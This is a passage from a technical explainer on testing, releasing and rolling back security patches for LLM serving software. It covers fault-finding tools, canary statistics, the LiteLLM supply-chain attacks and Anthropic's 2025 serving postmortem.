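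Suppose, for illustration, that *N* is 5 and *ε* is 0.5. In one case, the original answer continues with "so" and the replay with "thus", and the replay assigns them probabilities of 0.44 and 0.46. Then Δ = ln 0.46 − ln 0.44 ≈ 0.04, a near tie. In another case, the original answer gives a total of 63 and the replay gives 87. If each number is a single token and the replay assigns 87 a probability of 0.90 and 63 a probability of 0.002, then Δ ≈ 6.1. A clean run would hardly ever have produced 63, so something in the server probably interfered.

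The rule is deliberately cautious. It checks only the first difference, so GRIEF misses a real corruption that comes after a harmless near tie.

### What GRIEF found

Zhao and colleagues report 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang. Developers confirmed ten of them, and two have CVE numbers. But the counts in the paper's table add up to only 13: seven cases of corrupted state, four of abnormal performance and two crashes or hangs. The confirmed cases in the table total ten, including all seven cases of corrupted state.

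To test how one of the corruptions, CVE-2026-7141, affects answers, the researchers gave school mathematics problems to an 8-billion-parameter model. They ran each problem alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggered the fault, ten times each. The ordinary request didn't change the answers, but the triggering request changed some of them. In one problem, the model left 24 baby outfits out of the final sum in all ten trials with the triggering request, answering 63 instead of 87. The server reported no error, and the answer read normally.

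The attacker could make an answer wrong but apparently could not control what it said, since three unrelated trigger texts led to exactly the same wrong output. Some of the damage was less serious than a wrong sum. In another problem, the model reached the right answer but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space, and the scoring program took the wrong number from the unfinished text.

The performance test used eight ordinary clients and one attacker, who never had more than one request running. Before the attack, the median time to first token was 12.1 milliseconds. During the 47-minute attack it rose to 18.8 seconds, which understates the delay because only 16 of the ordinary requests received a first token. The server stayed up and reported no errors, so a staging test that checked only the server's health would have missed the problem. When the attack stopped, the median time to first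 token returned to 12.2 milliseconds.

GRIEF found a crash in SGLang after about two minutes. The crash required a nearly full cache, prompts of very different lengths, simultaneous requests for the base model and two adapters, and a burst of requests for one of the adapters. SGLang could handle each condition separately. The logs just before the crash looked mostly normal because the requests that caused it had come some time earlier. Replaying the saved trace, however, crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds.

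A trace that reproduces the fault is particularly valuable because automatic diagnosis is still poor. Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (*Beyond Microservices*, 2026) deliberately caused faults in an eight-GPU vLLM cluster and tried 24 methods of finding the source, most of them designed for ordinary web services. Methods that combined several kinds of data did best, while those that relied on following requests between components largely failed. In an LLM service, much of the processing of a request happens inside a single program.

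GRIEF's searches used a model with 0.5 billion parameters and lasted eight hours per engine. Finding this many faults in so little time suggests that more remain. The small model let the researchers run many traces quickly, and scheduling and cache faults often don't depend on the weights. But these searches can't find faults that need another type of model or several GPUs, and latency would differ with a large model. An operator could reasonably run the same kind of search on a small model, then a shorter test with the production model and hardware.

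### Faults without any symptom

GRIEF detects most cache faults through their effects, but many faults have no effect that a client could see. When Cheong and colleagues replayed the 29 older faults, most showed no symptoms. Faults without symptoms still matter because a later change to the engine could turn a harmless wrong read into a corrupted answer.

Their tool, KVGuard, checks the cache directly. It records which requests may read or write each block and which entries already hold valid data, and it raises an error as soon as the engine breaks these rules. It caught all 37 faults and gave no false alarms. The eight new faults are the stronger evidence, since the researchers could design the checks with the older ones in mind. Cheong and colleagues suggest using a fuzzer to generate the traffic while KVGuard checks the cache.

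KVGuard is meant mainly for testing. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it increased the time per output token by an average of 3.0% in vLLM and 7.4% in SGLang, but with a very small model and long prompts, it made SGLang more than ten times slower. The slowdown also changes the timing of requests, which could hide timing-dependent faults, so operators should also run the load test without KVGuard. The tool doesn't check for hash collisions like those that let attackers substitute cached text in vLLM.

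### How Alibaba checks a new version

Alibaba's RTP-LLM supports about 100 models, too many to test in every configuration after each change. Guo and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that when a change affects a shared component, the team selects test configurations according to the models, number formats, ways of splitting a model over GPUs, and request paths involved. A patch to an image decoder, for example, would mean testing the vision models first. The team runs a broader set of tests before a production release to catch unexpected effects.

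Each comparison of answers specifies the prompt, the sampling settings, the reference output and how far the new output may differ from it. Setting that tolerance takes judgement. If it's too strict, harmless rounding differences make the test fail and engineers learn to ignore failures, but if it's too loose, the test misses real faults.

The team also tests whether the engine releases memory properly. These tests repeatedly allocate and free cache blocks, cancel requests and let others time out, then check that the expected number of blocks is available. Suppose 1% of requests are cancelled, each cancelled request leaves one block locked, and the cache has 50,000 blocks. The cache would run out of blocks after five million requests, or about 14 hours at 100 requests per second. Counting the free blocks before and after 100 cancellations would reveal the leak almost immediately.

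Releasing memory too early is just as bad, because another request may then overwrite data the engine is still using. Alibaba's tests therefore check the order of events as well as the final count.

A clean test report can also mean that some tests never ran. If a machine with a certain GPU is offline and the test system skips its cases, the report will contain no failures for that GPU. Alibaba checks for missing results and performance measurements, and records when a baseline is absent or a measurement is invalid. When the test system changes, the team compares the test cases, hardware and settings with those it used before. Smaller operators could copy these checks with little effort, for instance by refusing to release a build unless the number of completed tests matches the number planned.

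Guo and colleagues report results for one hosted model service in one cluster over about 80 days. The share of failed requests declined over successive updates and stayed below 0.01% on nearly all later days. Of the failures, 40.9% came from connection problems and timeouts between machines, 34.6% from execution errors and missed deadlines, 19.4% from a lack of memory or other resources, and 4.8% from loading or moving cached data.

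These figures show that a service can become more reliable while its software changes often. How much the tests contributed is unclear, because some updates fixed known bugs and there is no comparable service without the tests. An error rate also counts only requests that fail visibly, so an answer of 63 instead of 87 would count as a success. Alibaba's optional monitor for repeated text in answers covers one of the signs that Liu and colleagues identified, but it would not detect a wrong sum.

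### Faults that appear only under sustained traffic

Guo and colleagues found that some faults in correctness, cache consistency and overload handling appear only under sustained traffic, on mixed hardware or across a large fleet. Functional tests and small benchmarks may never show them.

Staging tests miss rare faults partly because they send too few requests. If a fault affects a fraction *q* of requests, independently of one another, a test needs about 3/*q* requests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. For a fault that affects one request in a million, that is about three million requests, which take more than eight hours to send at 100 per second. In a service that handles ten million requests a day, the same fault would occur about ten times a day. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that staging reproduces the conditions that cause the fault and that the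 test detects the fault when it happens.

An operator can expose some of these faults sooner by making staging harsher than production. A smaller cache fills up sooner, so the engine discards and reloads data more often. Cancelling more requests puts more strain on the code that cleans up after them. These tests should supplement the ones that match production, since a smaller cache may also cause failures that production would never have. They also can't imitate a large fleet, where hundreds of machines may run different chips and restart at different times.

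### Replaying users' prompts

Recorded production traffic makes a very realistic load because it contains the actual mix of prompt lengths, shared prefixes, pauses and cancellations, which someone inventing a test would probably get wrong.

Replaying recorded production traffic copies users' prompts into an environment where more engineers often have access and logs are more detailed. Testing a security patch adds to the risk because the control run uses the old build, so real prompts would pass through a server with a known vulnerability while the team deliberately triggers it. If the vulnerability lets a request read other people's data from memory, as Ollama's did, a successful test could write a customer's contract into a test log.

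Copies of user conversations used in a staging test can remain after it ends, in logs, cache storage and reference answers kept for later comparisons. If a user asks the company to delete a conversation, the company has to find those copies too. The EU's data-protection rules generally require organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, so an operator would need a good reason to use real conversations instead of artificial prompts.

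Generated text is enough for most tests of the serving layer. The operator can leave out the real text and record only when each request arrived, how many tokens went in and out, which adapter and settings it used, whether the client cancelled, and how much of its opening it shared with earlier requests. A program can then generate text with the same lengths and the same pattern of shared openings. GRIEF's prompts are similar, with a controlled shared opening followed by text specific to each family. The operator should mark matching openings with random labels instead of hashes of the real text, because someone who obtained the recording could test guesses against a hash.

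Artificial text changes some behaviour. Speculative decoding works better when the next words are easy to predict, so random words would reduce its success rate and alter the load on the GPUs. Tests of answer quality need meaningful prompts, which staff can write or take from public collections. Cheong and colleagues used ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. If a fault depends on something that only real users write, the operator may not see it until the new version receives real traffic.

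## Releasing a patch in steps

Staging tests can't catch every fault, so operators release a new version in steps. With a security patch, a slower release leaves the API exposed for longer, because every replica without the patch still has the vulnerability.

A careful release has six steps:

1. The operator pins the dependencies, which means listing the exact version and hash of every library the software uses.
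2. The CI/CD pipeline builds one image from that list, signs it and stores it where nobody can alter it.
3. Automated gates test the image and stop the release if a test fails.
4. A canary release gives the new version a small share of real traffic.
5. The operator widens the release in several steps.
6. The last old replica shuts down, and the operator confirms that every running replica has the new image.

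### Pinned libraries and a sealed image

Unless a library's version is pinned, a build installs whichever version is newest. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the gateway discussed earlier, to PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they stayed there for about 40 minutes. Anyone who installed LiteLLM in that time without pinning a version could have received one. The project's official Docker image has pinned dependencies and was unaffected.

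Pinning also blocks good updates. If a media decoder gets a security fix, a pinned build keeps using the old decoder until somebody changes the list.

The pipeline should also request container images by digest. Most people request an image by its tag, a label such as `latest`, which the publisher can move to a different image at any time. A request by digest either returns the exact image that was tested or fails. Rebuilding the image between staging and production would put an untested image into production, so anything that differs between the two, such as passwords and addresses, should come from outside the image.

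A signature also proves that the image came from whoever holds a certain private key, though not that its contents are safe. LiteLLM has signed its Docker images since version 1.83.0, which followed the March attack. It recommends checking them against a copy of the public key from a fixed point in the project's history, because nobody can change that copy later.

The gates then run the staging tests automatically. A pipeline should stop if the signature is invalid or if any test failed or did not run.

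### Canary, rolling and blue-green release

In a blue-green release, the operator starts a complete second set of replicas with the new version (green) beside the old set (blue), then moves traffic to the green set. According to AWS's *Blue/Green Deployments*, SageMaker, Amazon's service for running models, keeps the blue set until the green one has run smoothly for a "baking period", then shuts the blue set down.

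A rolling release replaces the replicas in batches, so the operator needs spare machines for only one batch at a time. AWS's *Use rolling deployments* recommends this method for large models and for services with many machines.

A canary release sends a limited share of traffic to the new version until somebody decides whether it is good, and an operator can combine it with either method. AWS explains that SageMaker's canary mode moves a small portion of the traffic to the green set, then moves the rest if all goes well. Its linear mode moves the traffic in several equal steps. If nobody acts on the result, a canary only slows the release down. Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements: a way to deploy to part of the service, a way to evaluate the result, and a release process that takes the evaluation into account.

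The choice between blue-green and rolling deployment hardly matters for an ordinary web service, because spare servers are cheap and start in seconds. It matters more for large models, because spare GPUs are expensive and replicas start slowly. Suppose a service has 16 replicas of 8 GPUs each, 128 GPUs in all, and a new replica takes 10 minutes to start and load its weights.

| Method | Spare GPUs needed | Time until every replica is new |
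|---|---|---|
| Blue-green | 128 | 10 minutes, plus the baking period |
| Rolling, four replicas at a time | 32 | 40 minutes |
| Rolling, one replica at a time | 8 | 160 minutes |
| One at a time, stopping the old replica first | 0 | 160 minutes, with 15 replicas serving |

Few operators keep 128 GPUs idle in case they need to release a patch. AWS said it added rolling updates to SageMaker because blue-green updates effectively doubled the number of machines a customer needed (*Amazon SageMaker Inference now supports rolling update for inference component endpoints*, 2025). An operator with no spare GPUs can still do a rolling release at a quiet time of day, when 15 replicas are enough.

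The assumed 10 minutes is realistic. A replica needs almost seven minutes just to read 400 gigabytes of weights at 1 gigabyte per second. If all 16 replicas load at once from the same storage, they share its bandwidth, and a blue-green release may take much longer than the table shows.

Stopping an old replica also takes time. The gateway first drains it, which means sending it no new requests and letting it finish the answers it is streaming. At 50 tokens per second, an answer of 30,000 tokens takes ten minutes. In the one-at-a-time release, the next new replica needs the old one's GPUs, so a ten-minute drain in every round would double the total to 320 minutes. Operators can set a deadline and cut off any answers still running, but those requests then fail. A deadline is particularly useful for a security patch, because an attacker could otherwise keep a vulnerable replica running by requesting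 a very long answer.

A new replica also starts with an empty KV cache. Some of Alibaba's applications get 80% of their prompt tokens from the cache. At that hit rate, a replica with an empty cache has to process five times as many prompt tokens as usual. Replacing many replicas at once can therefore overload a service that normally has enough GPUs. A cache stored on other machines may survive the restart if the new version can read the old format. If the flaw let attackers corrupt cached text, the operator should empty that cache anyway.

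### How many requests a canary needs

The calculation for rare faults in staging also applies to a canary. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 373 requests. That many requests is enough if a single occurrence is unmistakable, such as a crash with a new error message.

Most faults are harder to recognise, because the old version fails sometimes as well. Suppose 1.0% of requests fail on the old version and the fault raises this to 1.8% on the new one. The number of requests needed on each version is roughly

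*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is 0.010 and *p*₂ is 0.018. The result is about 3,400. The number 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the versions are equally good, and 0.84 sets the chance of noticing the difference at 80%. So even after 3,400 requests, the canary would miss one such fault in five.

How long this takes depends on the traffic. One canary replica out of 16 gets a sixteenth of the requests. A service that receives 100 requests per second collects 3,400 of them on the canary in about nine minutes, but a service that receives one per second needs 15 hours. A small operator can't wait that long for every patch, so it has to rely more on staging tests or accept that its canary will reveal only severe faults.

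The formula also assumes a fair comparison, which is difficult with large models. A canary with an empty cache looks slow beside replicas that have been running for days, so the operator should compare it with an old replica restarted at the same time. If the gateway preferentially routes requests to replicas with a matching cache, continuing conversations will go to the old replicas and new conversations to the canary. The operator can avoid this by randomly assigning whole conversations to the two versions, but requests from one conversation tend to fail together, so 3,400 requests provide less evidence than 3,400 independent ones would.

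Watching more measurements makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent measurements, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. By Google's standard, a canary should catch bad releases with high confidence and raise no false alarms on good ones. A reasonable way to get closer to that standard is to choose a few measurements beforehand and repeat the comparison before stopping a release over a small difference.

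### One unpatched replica is enough for an attacker

A canary limits how many users a faulty patch can harm, but it does much less to limit an attacker, who can keep sending requests until one reaches an unpatched replica. If a fraction *f* of the replicas have the patch and the gateway routes requests at random, the chance of reaching an unpatched replica within *n* tries is 1 − *f*^*n*.

| Replicas patched | Tries for a 90% chance of reaching an unpatched one |
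|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 1 |
| Half | 4 |
| 90% | 22 |
| 15 of 16 | 36 |

Twenty-two requests is a normal number for a single customer. An attacker can reach other replicas by starting new conversations, even though many gateways keep each conversation on the same replica. If the flaw lets an attacker run commands, one vulnerable replica may expose credentials that all 16 share.

A partial release protects people if the operator controls whose requests reach the patched replicas. The operator could send requests from new or unknown accounts only to patched replicas, and requests from long-standing customers to the unpatched ones. This is imperfect, since a trusted customer's program may pass on a malicious link from somebody else. A workaround at the gateway, if one exists, covers both patched and unpatched replicas during the release.

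Maintainers can also release a patch in steps by giving it to some customers before others. LiteLLM did this in October with the fix for a critical flaw that affected only installations with an enterprise licence (LiteLLM, 2026). The flaw could let a stranger become an administrator of the gateway and, in some configurations, run code on the machine. LiteLLM had a fix on 6 October and put it in a private registry for its enterprise customers. It published the fix and the advisory on 27 October.

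LiteLLM's reason is that anyone can now use an AI model to compare two releases and find what the new one fixes. It assumes that attacks, which used to start after an advisory, now start after a release. If that is right, maintainers can no longer protect users by publishing a fix quietly and explaining it later.

LiteLLM calls the trial a success but does not say how many customers upgraded in time. It had to build, test and publish every release twice, and its release engineers spent most of the three weeks on backports (copies of fixes made for older versions). The delay ran a week over plan because LiteLLM struggled to make sure that every affected customer knew about the fix and had installed it. This flaw also happened not to affect the free version. If a flaw affected everyone, users without a contract would be unprotected while they waited, and LiteLLM is still considering how to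 include them.

### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and deploys them to small canary groups first. *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains three faults in Anthropic's serving software that got past all of these checks in August and September 2025. One of the faults began with a repair, though none involved a security patch.

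Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for a coming version that could read up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", meaning a user's later requests would probably go to the same wrong server as the first, so a few users had a persistently bad experience while most noticed nothing.

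On 25 August, a misconfiguration on the TPU servers gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and generated code might contain obvious syntax errors.

**One fix exposed another bug.** To choose the next token, the software computes a probability for every candidate, discards the unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token occasionally disappeared when users turned randomness off, and they added a workaround. The token disappeared because two parts of the calculation used different precision and could disagree about which token was most probable. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for the TPU, converted some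 steps to 32 bits for speed.

In August 2025 the engineers rewrote this code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which now seemed unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, a shortcut that finds the most probable tokens quickly. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome.

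| Fault | Began | Models affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix released 4 September; complete on Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September, and still under way on Bedrock when Anthropic published its account |
| Stray characters | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rollback on 2 September |
| Lost tokens | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollback for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September; for Sonnet 4 as a precaution |

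Anthropic dates the stray characters in the two Opus models to 25 to 28 August. According to a status notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the problem in Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours, ended early on 28 August, and came from a rollout of the inference software that Anthropic had since reversed for that model. So Opus users probably got their fix several days before Sonnet users did.

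A fault in 0.8% of requests will almost certainly occur during any canary of reasonable size. But the affected requests did not register as server errors, and Anthropic's evaluations missed the lower quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, which protected users but made the faults harder to reproduce.

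Because the faults overlapped and each had different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. A canary for that change would have had to measure answer quality, which people don't usually think to check when they adjust a load balancer.

Afterwards, Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with an exact calculation, at a small loss of efficiency, and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also planned better tools for investigating users' complaints while protecting their privacy.

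Security patches often replace a workaround. It is safer to release the patch with the workaround still in place and remove the workaround in a later release. This might not have caught the compiler bug any earlier, but operators could have traced a drop in quality to one change instead of two.

In spring 2026, Anthropic had further trouble in Claude Code and related products, but not in its API. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change that should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user returned to a conversation after an hour, but a bug made it clear the reasoning again at every later turn. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public build. For changes that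 might make answers worse, it has promised broader evaluations, gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a new version runs for a while before the release goes further.

### Attacks through the update channel

A release pipeline can put code on every server, which makes it an attractive target. Attackers compromised releases of at least two serving packages in 2026.

The March attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security scanner the project ran in its pipeline. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an exploited Trivy dependency exposed an API token, which the attackers used to upload the two malicious versions that collected passwords and keys. They published straight to PyPI, bypassing the project's pipeline. A month later, malicious versions 2.6.0 to 2.6.2 of Xinference, a platform for running models, appeared on PyPI. The maintainers withdrew them after users reported suspicious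 behaviour. *TeamPCP strikes again* (Satou, 2026) attributes both attacks to a group called TeamPCP, which has denied involvement in the Xinference attack.

After the March attack, LiteLLM introduced a new pipeline with isolated environments and stricter controls. In October attackers took over that pipeline and used it to publish the malicious version 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces this attack to May, when somebody accidentally put an internal tool's master key in a public repository. The team removed the file and noted that they needed to cancel the key, but never did. On 10 October an attacker used the key to get into the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers.

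The attacker used the owner's token to point the release process at their own repository, whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. Publishing a release normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule the same week to speed up releases and backports, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

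Wang points out that even without the hurry, the attacker could have used the owner's token to switch the rule off. The relaxed rule did make the attack harder to notice, because an approval by a second engineer looked normal in the logs.

Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, explains that LiteLLM's real pipeline had built and signed the malicious packages, so their signatures and recorded origin looked correct. The Docker tags `latest` and `main-stable` also pointed to infected images. The packages were on PyPI for less than two hours, and the images were available for about an hour longer. Wiz estimated that there were about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The number of victims is probably lower, since one company's build system can download a package many times.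 No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, but within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen Amazon credentials.

A canary release offers no protection against this kind of attack. The malware ran whenever Python started, so the first canary replica would have given up its secrets before it answered a request. A staging server could have done the same. Other precautions would have helped:

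- Operators who requested images by digest did not receive the new version automatically.
- The source code that LiteLLM had tagged as 1.107.0 was clean, so an operator who built the image from that source would have avoided the malware. Comparing the published package with the source would have revealed it.
- Separate, weaker credentials for staging and canary servers limit what an attacker can steal from them.
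- Outbound filtering would have blocked the connection to the attacker's look-alike domain.

Cornelißen also recommends waiting a few days before installing new releases. That would have kept operators off version 1.107.0, but delaying an urgent patch leaves a known vulnerability open.

Automatic updates make flaws in an updater more dangerous, as two flaws in Ollama's Windows version show. According to CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national computer emergency team, the updater's function for checking a download's signature always reported success (CVE-2026-42248). The updater also used unchecked text from the update server's reply to decide where to save the file (CVE-2026-42249). Together, the flaws let an attacker who controlled that reply put a program in the folder whose contents Windows runs at every login. Ollama installs updates silently, so the user would see nothing.

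The difficult part is controlling the reply. Hartmann (2026), in *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week*, considers this well within reach on hotel or conference Wi-Fi. By contrast, Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* reports that the attacker would have to break into the update servers, already have a foothold on the computer, or intercept the encrypted connection with a forged certificate. If so, an ordinary Wi-Fi network would not be enough. The flaws matter more for developers' laptops than for large fleets, which rarely run Windows.

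The security company Striga reported both flaws in January 2026 and got almost no response. Ollama merged a fix on 11 May, but by the next day no release contained it. In the meantime, Striga advised users to turn off automatic downloads, a setting only added in version 0.17.1, which also fixed the memory flaw. Turning them off closed the hole, but users again had to notice each security update themselves, and Ollama's release notes had left out the memory flaw. The updater now accepts only programs signed by Ollama.

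### How API customers can gate their provider's changes

Customers of a hosted API get their provider's patches without choosing them. They can try a new model before switching to it, but the software that runs a model can change while the model's name stays the same, as happened at Anthropic.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that customers state their requirements as numbers in a "production contract" and test for them. The tests are grouped by what could go wrong, and each group has its own threshold, so that a better average can't hide an important failure. In their example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, all JSON output must have the correct format, and the security tests must find no violations. A "compatibility gate" compares new results with these thresholds and calls for a review if any threshold isn't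 met.

The gate can block a new model version because the customer decides when to switch. If the model changes silently, the gate can only alert the customer afterwards, and the customer then has to adapt the prompt or move to a fallback. The gate therefore needs to run regularly, perhaps every few hours, and not only before the customer's own releases.

Chishti and colleagues tried the idea with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Authentication and database code stayed stable across models, while tasks with a strict output format often broke. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in an extra layer of data. This supports testing by category, though the trial was small and done by hand, and it used the chat website instead of the API.

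They also report that a database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next, and suggest that Anthropic had silently changed its infrastructure. Chance could explain the difference equally well, since identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in another. Five runs are too few to tell, because a model that fails 10% of the time passes all five 59% of the time. To be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1%, a customer needs about 300 runs without a failure.

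A fallback is most useful if it doesn't share the main service's faults. Two of Anthropic's three faults never reached Bedrock or Vertex AI, and the third, a routing error, affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI. A customer with a tested connection to either could have moved there in late August and kept the same model. But Bedrock was the last of the platforms to get the routing fix. A customer who changes platform to avoid a faulty release may likewise move to one that has not yet received a security patch.

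## Rolling back a security patch

When a patched version slows down or gives worse answers under real traffic, operators usually perform a rollback, which returns the running service to its previous version. Three other actions resemble a rollback but affect the patch differently.

| Action | What runs afterwards | Does the patch stay? |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | The same version, with empty memory | Yes |
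| Configuration switch | The same version, with different settings | Yes, unless the setting controls the fix |
| Rollback | The previous version | No |
| Forward fix | A newer version | Yes |

Restarting replicas is sometimes enough to avoid a rollback. If a patched engine leaks cache blocks and would run out after 14 hours, restarting each replica every 12 hours keeps the service up and the patch in place. Changing a configuration setting can undo a patch without anyone thinking of it as a rollback. vLLM's fix for unsafe links relies on a list of approved domains, so an operator who empties the list because it blocks a customer's photographs reopens the vulnerability.

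### The previous version has a published hole

Rolling back is the right first step for most faulty releases. Joyner, McCune and colleagues point out in *Design for Recovery* that the operator's own changes cause a large share of the production problems that need human attention, so it makes sense to undo the latest change.

Rolling back a security patch restores the last version that ran reliably, but that version contains the vulnerability. The danger may be greater than before the upgrade because the advisory has come out since. Joyner and colleagues add that the older or better known a flaw is, the more likely attackers are to have reliable code for exploiting it. An operator who upgrades on the day of an advisory and rolls back two weeks later therefore probably faces more attackers than before.

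A blanket rule on rollbacks doesn't solve this problem. If operators allow every rollback, one may restore a known vulnerability, but if they forbid rollbacks, a faulty patch stays in service until somebody builds a newer version, which requires the build system to be working at the time.

### What an operator has to keep

A rollback needs the old image with all its libraries, stored where routine clean-up won't delete it. Replacing even one library can break the deployment. NVIDIA's *KV cache transfer* describes a deployment on Amazon's machines whose workers repeatedly crashed and restarted when it used the host's network library instead of the image's. An otherwise identical deployment with the image's own library worked on the same machines.

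Each image also needs its own start command and environment variables, since an old version may fail to start if given an option that only the new version supports. Keys should instead come from a separate store that a rollback doesn't change. If the operator replaced its keys after patching, the old configuration contains revoked keys, and restoring them would cut the service off from its storage. The operator should also keep the old model files if the upgrade changed them, because downloading hundreds of gigabytes can take longer than the rest of the rollback.

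Compiled files are easier to forget. When vLLM starts, it compiles parts of the model's code for the GPU and saves the results. vLLM's *torch.compile* says operators can copy the saved directory to other machines so they start faster. But according to PyTorch's *torch.compile caching tutorial*, the saved files work only with the same GPU and the same versions of PyTorch and Triton, a language for GPU programs. An operator who deleted the old directory after upgrading, and then had to roll back during an incident, would have to wait for the old version to compile everything again.

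vLLM chooses the directory from a hash of the engine's settings, PyTorch's settings and the model's code, so two versions with different code or settings should not share files. This protection depends on the hash including every setting that matters. vLLM's *config hashing refactor follow-ups* (2026) lists further work on a change that makes developers less likely to leave a new setting out by accident. Until that work is complete, giving each version its own directory is a cheap precaution.

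### When old and new versions run together

During a rollback, some machines run the old version while others still run the new one. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* explains that this can cause errors even if each version works on its own, because one machine may write data that another interprets differently.

At Amazon, the most common obstacle to a rollback is a change of protocol, meaning the format or timing machines use to exchange data. If a new version compresses what it saves to disk, the old version can't read it. A change in timing can also cause problems. Suppose servers signal each other every five seconds to show they are running, and close the connection when no signal arrives. If a new version sends the signal every ten seconds, old servers will disconnect from new ones that are working normally.

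Large language models add another problem because many large services process prompts on prefill machines and generate answers on decode machines, so the KV cache has to move between them. In the process vLLM (2026) describes, each machine registers its cache memory and divides it into blocks, identified by address, length and device number. After an initial handshake, the decode machine copies the blocks it needs directly from the prefill machine's memory.

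The blocks are raw memory, so the decode machine needs their format in advance. A block of 32,768 bytes could hold 16,384 numbers of 16 bits or 32,768 numbers of 8 bits. If the machine read the block in the wrong format, it would compute its answer from meaningless numbers.

To prevent this, the machines compare a hash during the handshake. vLLM's *NixlConnector Compatibility Matrix* lists what must match, including the vLLM version, the model, the attention software and the cache's number format. Rolling back all the prefill machines first would therefore stop the service, because none of them could work with the decode machines. Operators have to roll back matching groups instead, for example a quarter of the prefill machines together with a quarter of the decode machines. vLLM lets operators turn the check off at their own risk, but doing so to end an outage could replace a visible failure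 with wrong answers that nobody notices.

Amazon's engineers make format changes reversible by deploying them in two phases. First, every server learns to read the new format but continues to write the old one. The engineers verify that every server has the change, and usually wait a few days before the servers start writing the new format. They can undo either phase, but not both, because the original version can't read data in the new format.

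This method doesn't work for some security patches, such as the one for CVE-2025-32444, the pickle flaw in vLLM's connection to Mooncake. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-32444*, the patch replaced the functions that exchange pickled objects with ones that exchange plain bytes. A server that could read both formats would still unpack pickle, so it would still be vulnerable. Whether upgrading or going back, the operator has to switch all the machines that talk to each other at once, which requires either a short interruption or a second set of machines.

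Cached data that survives a restart needs similar care. AWS stores a format version with saved data, and an operator can do much the same for a KV cache by including the engine version in the lookup key. An old engine then never reads blocks that a newer one wrote, but it may start with an empty cache.

Operators often test upgrades but not rollbacks. A service may not return to its original state after a rollback, according to a paper on Amazon's DynamoDB database (quoted in Willison 2022). The DynamoDB team therefore rolls back new software on purpose and tests the result. AWS describes a three-stage test under simulated traffic. Engineers deploy the new version to half the servers, then to the rest, then roll it back in the same way. The test environment needs several servers that don't all change at once, so that the old and new versions run together. In one case, a change passed its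 tests because each service had only one server, then failed in production. For a security patch, this test belongs in staging, because a practice rollback in production would reopen the vulnerability.

### Alternatives to a plain rollback

The least drastic response to a faulty patch is to turn off only the feature that fails. AWS suggests building software with feature flags, which are settings that turn one part on or off without a rollback. If a patched engine gives wrong answers only during speculative decoding, the operator can turn that off and serve correct answers more slowly. But someone has to work out which feature is responsible, and if the fault is in the security fix itself, turning it off would bring back the vulnerability.

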